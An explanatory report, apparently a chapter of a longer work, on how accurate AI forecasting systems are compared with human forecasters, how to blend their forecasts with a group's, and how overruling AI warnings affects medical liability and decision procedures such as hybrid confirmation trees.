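### How accurate machine forecasters are in late 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters (Pros) with the ten AI systems that did best on a separate set of questions. It combines each side's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts the average scores into probabilities.

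| Round | AI team's average score | AI team's probability for what happened, if the Pros gave it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The best individual forecasters were still human. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Machine forecasters also vary widely. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so a group that hears a contrary forecast needs to know which system produced it.

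AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20, partway through the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that on an earlier version of the benchmark, superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

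Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and have not competed since. The institute compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which Hatch also wrote for Good Judgment, adds that the newer systems and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions. These objections are sound, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

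Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams, and teams did better than individuals in randomised research. But *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark compared AI systems with the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, which captures the benefit of combining forecasts but not of discussion.

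The Metaculus contests partly answer both objections. According to Metaculus, the Pros in the spring round answered the same questions as the AI systems over the same period, and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. They still did not beat the AI team by a statistically significant margin. Hatch replies that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, whose team process is more specific. That may matter, but Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, and nobody has yet run the contest it proposes.

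Another objection, from Good Judgment, is that many of ForecastBench's questions can be settled with sports or climate records, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. On questions like those in the tests, a team of good forecasters has no reason to assume that a leading AI system is the weaker forecaster. Much less is known about how the two compare on other kinds of questions.

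### Why a less accurate forecaster can deserve weight

Alur and colleagues, at a laboratory owned by the investment firm Bridgewater, built a system in which ten AI agents search the news and forecast separately, and another agent then investigates their disagreements. The researchers compared the system's forecasts with prediction-market prices and calculated which blend of the two would have had the lowest Brier score. In the table, a weight of 0.33 means the blend is one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price.

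| | Heavily traded markets | Market questions on ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,610 | 76 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Best weight for the AI | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Blend's Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but the blend was more accurate than either. Suppose, for example, that a market gives two events chances of 50% and 20%, an AI gives them 80% and 56%, and only the first happens. The market scores 0.145 and the AI 0.177, where lower is better. With a one-third weight on the AI, the blended forecasts are 60% and 32%, and they score 0.131. Although the AI was badly wrong about the second event, blending improved the first forecast by more than it worsened the second.

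In general, if w is the AI's weight and D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, then

blend's score = w × AI's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × D

The first two terms are the average of the two scores, and the last is the benefit of disagreement. The best weight is

w = 1/2 − (AI's score − market's score) / 2D

The results for the heavily traded markets imply that D was about 0.045, a typical gap of 21 percentage points between the AI and the market. The formula then gives 1/2 − 0.015/0.09 = 0.33, the same weight that Alur and colleagues found. If D had been 0.015 or less, a typical gap of at most about 12 points, the AI would have deserved no weight, because its departures from the market would have been mainly errors. As in the earlier calculations about independent errors, an advisor's value depends on how it differs from the group as well as on how often it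 is right.

A weight of one-third can be enough to change a group's decision. If a group gives a danger a 2% chance and an AI like this one forecasts 30%, the group would move to about 11%. That is well above the earlier 4.8% threshold for acting, even though the group would still think the danger unlikely. However, Alur and colleagues calculated one weight for all 1,610 questions, and the right weight may be higher or lower for disagreements this large. The questions are also not independent tests, because they came from only 322 markets, each forecast at five different times.

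On average, people give advice a weight of about one-third, but the benefit comes from blending the forecasts on each question. If a group adopted the AI's forecast on a random third of questions and ignored it on the rest, its expected score would be about 0.116, worse than if it always ignored the AI.

On ForecastBench's market questions, by contrast, the AI did better than the market, and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse. This doesn't show that a crowd's opinion is worthless to a strong AI, because with only 76 questions, the AI's best weight in the combined forecast could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.42 to 1. The AI had also already seen the market price when it made its forecasts, so it is unsurprising that adding the price again did not help. This version scored 0.075, while a version that had not seen the price scored 0.085.

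### What may lie behind a contrary forecast

An AI's forecast can differ from a group's for reasons that have little to do with the event. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. They corrected for this by raising the odds of each forecast to the power of 1.73, which improved the system's score on 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.114 to 0.108. Suppose a team gives an event 5% and an uncorrected model gives it 15%. The correction turns 15% into 4.7%, which is close to the team's forecast. A forecast of 30% would become 19%, which still disagrees with the team's. Newer models may need less correction, so a team would need to check its own system's record before applying the same one.

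The AI may also lack recent news. On 64 markets that had not yet closed when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 with a search tool and 0.361 without one, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. A team can fairly easily check whether the AI has the latest news, even when it can't judge the forecast.

A machine forecast may also be contrary by chance, because the same model can give quite different forecasts when asked the same question again. A warning that appears in one run out of ten is weaker evidence than one that appears in all ten, although ten runs of one model can share a mistake.

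The researchers also tested three ways of handling disagreement among machines when combining the ten agents' forecasts. A simple average scored 0.1140, where lower is better. When another model read all ten arguments and gave its own forecast, the score worsened to 0.1168 because the model tended to give outlying opinions too much weight. The best score, a slight improvement to 0.1125, came from a model that identified what the agents disagreed about, searched for the missing facts, and changed the average only if it was highly confident in the change.

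### What forecasters do with machine advice

The psychologists Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Teams may therefore ignore a machine's forecast even if they say they welcome its advice, or be influenced by it even if they say they are sceptical.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a project of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested combinations of people and machines on a large scale before language models were widely used. In one part, 1,085 users worked on 398 forecasting problems with a system called SAGE, which combined their forecasts with those of statistical models. SAGE was more accurate than a human-only baseline. This supports combining human and machine forecasts, but it does not show how people respond to a contrary forecast, because averaging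 in a machine's forecasts can improve a crowd's even if nobody changes their mind.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on individuals. In the study, 991 people recruited online forecast six events, with an AI assistant available throughout. One group's assistant was instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters. Another's was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts.

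Both of the stronger assistants, surprisingly including one designed to forecast poorly, improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. However, one unusual question strongly affected the results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%, so the quality of advice may have mattered.

The assistant that made exaggerated forecasts may have helped because people used its facts and arguments without accepting its probabilities, or because even those forecasts were better than their own. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the control group's model was weaker and also gave no numerical advice. Participants could also consult the assistant before forming an opinion, so we cannot tell from the gains how they responded when it contradicted them. Schoenegger and colleagues expected people using the same assistant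 to make more similar forecasts, which would weaken the crowd's combined forecast, but they found no consistent evidence of this.

In the pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 26 teams of three forecast ten Polymarket questions each, and 14 of the teams had access to a language model. Team members worked together but entered their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they had used it.

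| Source of the forecasts | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than those without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to support an existing guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. If they asked it only for supporting arguments, they were unlikely to see a contrary forecast.

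The nine who reasoned with the model asked what could upset the expected course of events and used the model for the parts that depended on data. Their accuracy was close to the market's but did not quite match it, although the paper describes it as "matching or even exceeding" the market's. They scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to see other points of view. But Ming did not assign people to these ways of working, so the same people might have forecast well however they used the AI.

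There are other reasons for caution. Ming describes the study as preliminary and excluded one participant whose Brier score was −0.005. A Brier score is an average of squared numbers and cannot be negative, so the data or the calculation must contain an error. The people who mostly adopted the AI's answers also scored much worse than the weakest of the four models (0.071), so they cannot simply have copied the models' answers.

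Ming's teams never had to agree on a forecast, so the pilot cannot show whether a team would defend its shared view against the model. Few experiments have studied forecasting teams that deliberate with an AI and then agree on one answer. The closest evidence comes from the group experiments described earlier, in which people predicted reoffending or solved puzzles.

Prediction markets can include a machine's dissent without discussion. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes live markets in which people and trained algorithms traded on whether scientific findings would replicate, and reports that these hybrid markets can make such evaluations more reliable. If the price implies a 40% chance and an algorithm estimates 60%, the algorithm can buy and push the price up. People who disagree can sell, but if they ignore the algorithm, the price stays higher.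 A hospital team or committee has no such mechanism and can leave a warning unanswered.

### A forecast that Scott Alexander rejected

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander described his reaction to an unwelcome forecast. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. His movement was spending its money and energy on bringing about such a treaty.

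Alexander was alarmed, but he did not give up hope. He reasoned that the question fell outside the range where such systems are probably good, and that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. But he had just been writing about how other people would stubbornly ignore AI forecasters, and he criticised himself for his own reaction: "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview."

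His reason has some support. Tests of AI forecasters mostly use questions that resolve within months, not questions about an unprecedented treaty. Alexander (2026) reports in a later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year, but it went on to solve one.

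When a question falls outside the range on which an AI has been tested, forecasters have reason to trust its forecast less, but not to think it too low. The record of underestimating AI progress doesn't settle whether the forecast is too low, because faster progress could make governments keener on a treaty or leave them too little time to negotiate one. A weakness in the AI systems also doesn't make a campaigner's own estimate more reliable. Someone who had put the chance of a treaty at 10%, and gave a forecast of 2% a third of the weight, would end up at about 7%. With less trust in the AI they would stay closer to 10%, but only complete distrust would justify not moving at all.

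Alexander also seems to have applied his reason selectively. In the same essay, he asked the two systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. That question is also far outside the usual tests, but he was pleased when their answers of 7% and 8.8% agreed with each other and with a human superforecaster's 5% to 10%. Two relevant differences are that he had no similar human estimate for the treaty and that he had nothing at stake in the answer about colds.

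He could also have accepted the forecast without abandoning the treaty. The systems estimated how likely the treaty was to succeed, but a movement deciding where to spend its money needs to know how much its efforts would change that chance. If a campaign raised the chance from 1% to 2%, the treaty would still probably fail, but the extra percentage point might be worth the cost if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. Estimating how much a campaign would change the chance means answering a conditional question, and AI systems have been weaker at those.

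The outcome may never show which forecast was better. If there is no treaty, a forecast of 1% will have a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% will have one of 0.01, a difference too small to mean much on one question. The movement could learn more by asking the same systems about earlier steps, such as whether the two governments will open formal talks by a certain date, and recording its own forecasts alongside theirs.

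## Blame and legal liability for overruling the AI

A clinician who wrongly rejects a machine's warning may face a lawsuit in which the warning is evidence, whereas a forecaster who makes the same mistake gets a worse score. If the woman in the sepsis case goes home and dies, the hospital's log will record when the alert appeared and that the junior physician closed it. Her family's lawyer can then argue that the clinicians ignored a warning, while without the alert they could have argued that nothing pointed to sepsis.

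Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of dismissed warnings. In the earlier screening example, a careful panel that dismissed all 488 minority warnings would be right about 470 healthy patients and wrong about 18 sick ones. Only those 18 could sue over a missed disease, so a jury hearing their cases would not see how often the panel had correctly dismissed the same kind of warning.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

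Most malpractice cases settle out of the public record or take years to resolve, according to Penn State Health News in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), so researchers use hypothetical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, with more than 1,300 lay participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

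One version of each case did not mention AI. The others varied whether an AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
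| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| No mention of AI | 56.3% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 78.7% of participants in the lung cancer case sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, a higher share than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", but sympathise more with a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

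Jurors can hold an AI's warning against a radiologist without thinking AI is infallible. If the software found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible on the scan, and the flag gave the radiologist a specific reason to look again. The flag is weaker evidence if the software often flags healthy scans. If it flagged every scan, its flag would be no evidence that a careful radiologist should have seen this bleed. The software's error rate is therefore relevant evidence as well as a way to win sympathy for the radiologist.

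Hindsight makes a missed finding look more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. If an AI marked the abnormality, it was also pointed out to the radiologist at the time.

### Reading the scan twice

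Bernstein's team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan an AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage.

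In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient in 74.7% of cases (106 of 142) after the single reading and 52.9% (74 of 140) after the double reading. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* points out that the second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI. Those two figures come from separate experiments with different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

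The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so AuntMinnie's description of jurors penalising doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" the AI's finding does not fit the experiment. Jurors more likely saw the double reading as a sign of care. The experiment cannot show whether the radiologist's independent opinion helped, or simply the fact of looking twice.

The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury, so reading twice reduced the blame without improving the decision. A second reading may help in other cases if the radiologist really tries to find what the AI found, but it takes time that a busy department may not have. The clinicians in the sepsis case examined the patient before the warning appeared, which is equivalent to the first reading. For the equivalent of the second, one of them would have to return to her bedside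 and examine her again.

Jurors in both experiments read a short summary of the case. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers from both sides and discuss the case before reaching a verdict, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The radiologist in both experiments also decided alone, so the results don't show how jurors would judge a group that overruled an AI together. A jury might find it reassuring that three clinicians agreed, or might think all three ignored the same warning.

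### Heeding warnings that are probably false

Bernstein worries that fear of lawsuits will lead to more defensive medicine, in which clinicians order scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves. The threshold rule given earlier shows how this could happen. The threshold was 4.8% if a miss does a patient 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. But an unnecessary admission does the clinician little harm, while a lawsuit over a miss may do her a lot. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for her personally, her threshold is about 1%.

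She would then heed the careful panel's warnings, even though their 3.7% chance of being right is below the patients' threshold. Acting on a thousand of them would cause about 963 units of harm, while ignoring them would cause about 740. The AI's flag need not be the main reason for this distortion. In the brain-bleed case, the flag raised the chance of losing a lawsuit by about 30%, from 56.3% to 72.9%. If a clinician otherwise weighed misses and false alarms as patients would want, giving misses 30% more weight would lower her threshold only from 4.8% to 3.7%. A recorded warning may also make patients more likely to sue, but the experiments did not test that.

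The harm from heeding a false warning depends on how clinicians respond to it. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* reports that an AI flagged six of the 12 brain bleeds that trainee radiologists had missed, but also flagged 101 scans that showed no bleeding. If the trainees had correctly cleared all 101, about one in 18 of the AI's objections was right. Asking a senior radiologist to check 18 scans to catch one missed bleed seems a reasonable use of time. Withholding t-PA from 17 stroke patients who needed it would be much worse, and those patients might never learn that they went untreated because of a false alarm.

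Following an AI may also be legally safer than doctors think. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that even doctors who follow advice to give a nonstandard treatment probably run less legal risk than many assume.

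Pressure to heed warnings is not always harmful. More fear of blame might have made the endoscopists in the study by Roser and colleagues more accurate, because they often rejected correct advice. In signal detection terms, liability mainly changes how readily people accept warnings (response bias). It improves their ability to tell correct warnings from false ones (discrimination) only if it leads them to examine the evidence again. Other considerations also seem able to outweigh liability, since prescribers still override most drug-interaction alerts even though hospitals log their decisions.

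### Sharing blame with an advisor

Like clinicians, managers sometimes use advice to protect themselves. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked experienced managers to forecast sales after receiving advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI. Some advisors were "blamable", meaning that the manager's superiors respected them enough to accept their advice as an excuse. Managers with a blamable advisor focused on sharing responsibility, while those without one focused on accuracy. Managers preferred to share responsibility with a human rather than an AI, unless they thought the AI was socially competent.

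This is compatible with the mock-jury results, which suggest that a doctor is safer following the AI. The managers were thinking about what a boss would accept as an excuse, while the jurors were strangers judging a doctor after a disaster. An AI's advice can be a poor excuse for a mistake, and ignoring its correct warning can still make someone look worse.

People may also follow an algorithm because it looks objective. In an experiment reported in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023), people estimated a house's value, received an estimate from an estate agent or an algorithm, and then revised their own. Some were deciding whether to sell, while others had to report the value on a loan application, where they could expect someone to scrutinise it. When participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was, they relied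 on it more for the loan application than for the sale. Being told of a high but imperfect accuracy rate made them rely more on the estate agent in both situations, but had less effect on their reliance on the algorithm for the loan application. So publishing an AI's accuracy may make jurors more forgiving of people who overrule it without making people who expect scrutiny much more willing to follow it.

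People can be less willing to depart from advice when they have to explain why. Aschauer and colleagues cite a finding that forecasters changed recommended forecasts less often, and by smaller amounts, when they had to explain each change in writing. Requiring a reason for each override has been less effective in hospitals, perhaps because picking one from a list takes little effort.

People who want to avoid blame are most likely to follow the AI when outsiders will judge the decision, the harm will be obvious and the warning is on record. They are more likely to follow their colleagues when the people who will judge the decision distrust the AI, or when nobody is likely to trace the harm back to the decision. If the junior physician keeps the patient in hospital because of an alert that the whole department ignores, she may have to justify using the bed to her senior the next morning. A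 lawsuit for discharging the patient is much less likely and could be years away.

Agreeing with colleagues also offers protection from blame. Aschauer and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters protect their reputations by staying close to the consensus. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, a decision-maker who fears being wrong alone can avoid it only by siding with the AI, but a clinician in a team can also avoid it by siding with her colleagues. The AI may give a divided group, such as the chat groups that used COMPAS to break ties, a convenient way to avoid responsibility, but a unanimous group has less need of one.

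### Who should bear the liability

Few court decisions show how judges will handle such cases. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the human operator controls the technology. Legal duties of human oversight could reinforce that belief.

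Contracts can have the same effect. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, also described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. But Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

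The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants the law to move further in that direction. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets contract terms that shift vendors' liability to others. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants organisations that require physicians to use a particular AI, including hospitals and insurers, to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

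The AMA argues that physicians often cannot check what an AI's advice is based on. For example, software might recommend a plausible treatment without having all the laboratory results. State medical groups have raised similar concerns. The Kentucky Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026) is a resolution for its August meeting. It would make insurers and their software vendors share liability equally when an insurer uses AI to dictate what care is medically necessary. It would also ban insurance contracts that put all the legal blame on a physician who follows an insurer's mandatory algorithm.

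These proposals mostly protect physicians who follow a faulty AI. When a physician overrules a correct warning, the product has worked and the harm comes from ignoring the warning. A law that protected only those who follow the AI would give physicians another reason to heed warnings they believe are false. Disclosure would do more to help physicians who overrule the AI, since a defence lawyer could then show the jury how often its warnings are wrong.

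Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, because hospitals struggle to find faults in systems whose workings they cannot see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring performance could also produce the error rates that a physician would need in court.

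Bettelheim quotes no patients' representative on the AMA's proposals, although patients have the most to lose if every party avoids liability. If the law protected physicians while licence terms still protected developers, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance for AI companies would not solve this on its own, because an insurer normally pays only if the company it covers is liable.

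## Independent judgments, tie-breakers and devil's advocates

Fear of a lawsuit may make a clinician readier to accept warnings, but it does not help her tell which ones are correct. A hospital can instead ask someone who has not yet taken a side to settle a disagreement with the AI, or assign a person or a program to argue against the team's prevailing view. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on people working alone or on groups of strangers.

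### A second person breaks the tie

In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In the sepsis case, the junior physician would examine the patient and record an opinion before anyone opened the AI's assessment. If both favoured discharge, the patient would go home. If they disagreed, a second physician would examine her without knowing either opinion, and the hospital would follow that physician's judgment. A human therefore approves every decision, but nobody has to weigh the AI's advice against an answer they have already given.

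In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, in which one person sees the AI's answer and then decides. Their ten datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people working alone, who judged skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and the risk that offenders would be rearrested. To simulate the tree, the researchers took answers that people had given without AI help, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what the tree would have decided on each case. They did not run it with live participants.

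The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but this figure is strongly affected by the rearrest dataset, which had more than half of the cases and a gain of 5.8 points. The simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while independent tie-breakers reached the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The table applies these rates to the roughly 34 disagreements in every 100 cases.

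| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Correct in all 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| An independent tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI, every time | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On these averages, the tree gets no more answers right than always following the AI would. Its advantage is that a human approves each decision, which the law or professional ethics may require. However, the tree narrowed the gap in datasets where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead in datasets where they already did better.

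### What the tie-breakers did differently

Berger and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If p is the chance that a person is right, a is the chance that the AI is right, and all errors are independent, then

tree's accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. For ordinary advice,

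accuracy with advice = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH

As before, H (the hit rate) and F (the false alarm rate) are the shares of correct and wrong contrary advice that people accept.

In the earlier example, people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. With the average rates of H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, the tree would be right in 91.2% of cases and people with advice in 83.4%, slightly less often than the AI alone. The gain in the real data was smaller because the formula assumes that a tie-breaker is just as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In practice, cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

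The same two rates give the signal detection measures introduced earlier, discrimination (d′) and response bias (c). Since z(0.34) is about −0.41 and z(0.20) is about −0.84,

d′ = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = (0.41 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.63

A d′ of 0.43 is low. Someone with that discrimination and no bias would accept about 58% of correct contrary advice and 42% of wrong contrary advice. The c of 0.63 shows a strong tendency to reject advice, and people accepted only about 29% of the advice that contradicted them.

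The tie-breakers never saw the AI's advice, but if choosing the AI's answer counts as accepting it, their hit rate was 0.71 and their false alarm rate 0.53, which gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. They were therefore hardly better at separating the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones than the people who received advice, whose d′ was 0.43. The main difference was that the tie-breakers chose the AI's answer much more often. If the people who received advice had kept their d′ but had a c of −0.31, they would have been right in about 20.7 of the 34 disagreements, almost as many as the tie-breakers.

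Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary advice to both poor discrimination and reluctance to take advice. These averages suggest that reluctance accounts for most of the gap between the two procedures, although the datasets may differ. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how often people changed their minds.

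### When a tie-breaker is worth having

The tree needs a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

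The tie-breaker's skill matters a lot. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat ordinary advice by between 5.6 and 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With one from the bottom third, it did between 1 and 3.3 points worse. The researchers therefore suggest saving the most skilled people for breaking ties. The sepsis team instead had its senior physician give an opinion at the start, and the others may have followed it.

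A tie-breaker is little use if nobody can judge the case. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or similar help. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. At those rates, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 69%, because the second person's judgment is close to chance. If nobody on the night shift can recognise an unusual presentation of sepsis, asking another member of that shift will not reliably settle the disagreement.

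Live tie-breakers might also behave differently from the simulated ones. The people in the data were judging ordinary cases and did not know that their answers would decide anything. A physician who is called about a patient whose discharge form is already open may guess that colleagues want to send the patient home. A hospital could reduce this problem by also sending the second physician some cases on which everyone agreed, but that would take more of her time.

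### A group that has already agreed

The tree begins with one person, whereas a minority warning contradicts a whole group. If two of the three clinicians judged the patient separately, they have in effect already followed the tree. The first disagreed with the AI, the second sided with the first, and the patient goes home. A warning can never prevail under the tree against two people who reached the same view independently. But if the nurse and the junior physician went along with their senior, nobody has broken the tie between the senior and the AI. The hospital could then treat the whole group as the first person and ask an outsider to be the second.

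The earlier example of three people against one AI shows how much an outsider could contribute. If the three people always make the same mistakes, the AI has a 59% chance of being right. If an independent outsider as accurate as they are then sided with the AI, that chance would rise to 85%, and if the outsider sided with the group, it would fall to 26%. If the three people judged independently, the AI's chance would start at 8%, then rise to 26% if the outsider sided with the AI or fall to 2% if the outsider sided with the group.

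The outsider's vote should not always be final, though. Three independent people are still probably right even if the outsider sides with the AI. For a group whose members always make the same mistakes, the chance of danger is still 26% when the outsider agrees with the group. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the group should act on any chance above 4.8%, so it should heed the warning. Majority rule would reject the warning because it doesn't take into account how much worse a missed danger is.

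An outsider from the same department may also share the group's blind spots. Suppose the outsider judges exactly as the group does in half of all cases and independently in the rest. If the outsider sides with the AI, the chance that the AI is right still rises from 59% to 85%, because an outsider who disagrees with the group must have judged independently. If the outsider sides with the group, the chance falls only to 49%. The outsider's agreement with the AI is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement with the group.

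For rare dangers, an outsider would mostly filter out false alarms. In the earlier screening example, a careful panel received 488 minority warnings, of which 18 were correct. An independent outsider as careful as the panel would uphold about 14 of the correct warnings and 24 of the false ones. Acting only on the upheld warnings would result in about 95 units of harm, compared with 360 from ignoring every warning and 470 from acting on every warning. This doesn't count the effort of 488 reviews. Real reviewers may do much worse. In the London screening study, arbitration led to a recall for only a quarter of the previously missed cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged.

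### Collecting opinions before the group meets

A hospital could avoid some of these difficulties by changing the order of work, so that the AI's opinion counts before a consensus forms. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper, compare the tree with a majority vote of three people. If all errors are independent, the difference in accuracy is

tree − majority vote = 2p(1 − p)(a − p)

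The tree is therefore better whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person. In the example where people are 80% accurate and the AI is 85% accurate, the tree is right in 91.2% of cases and the majority vote in 89.6%.

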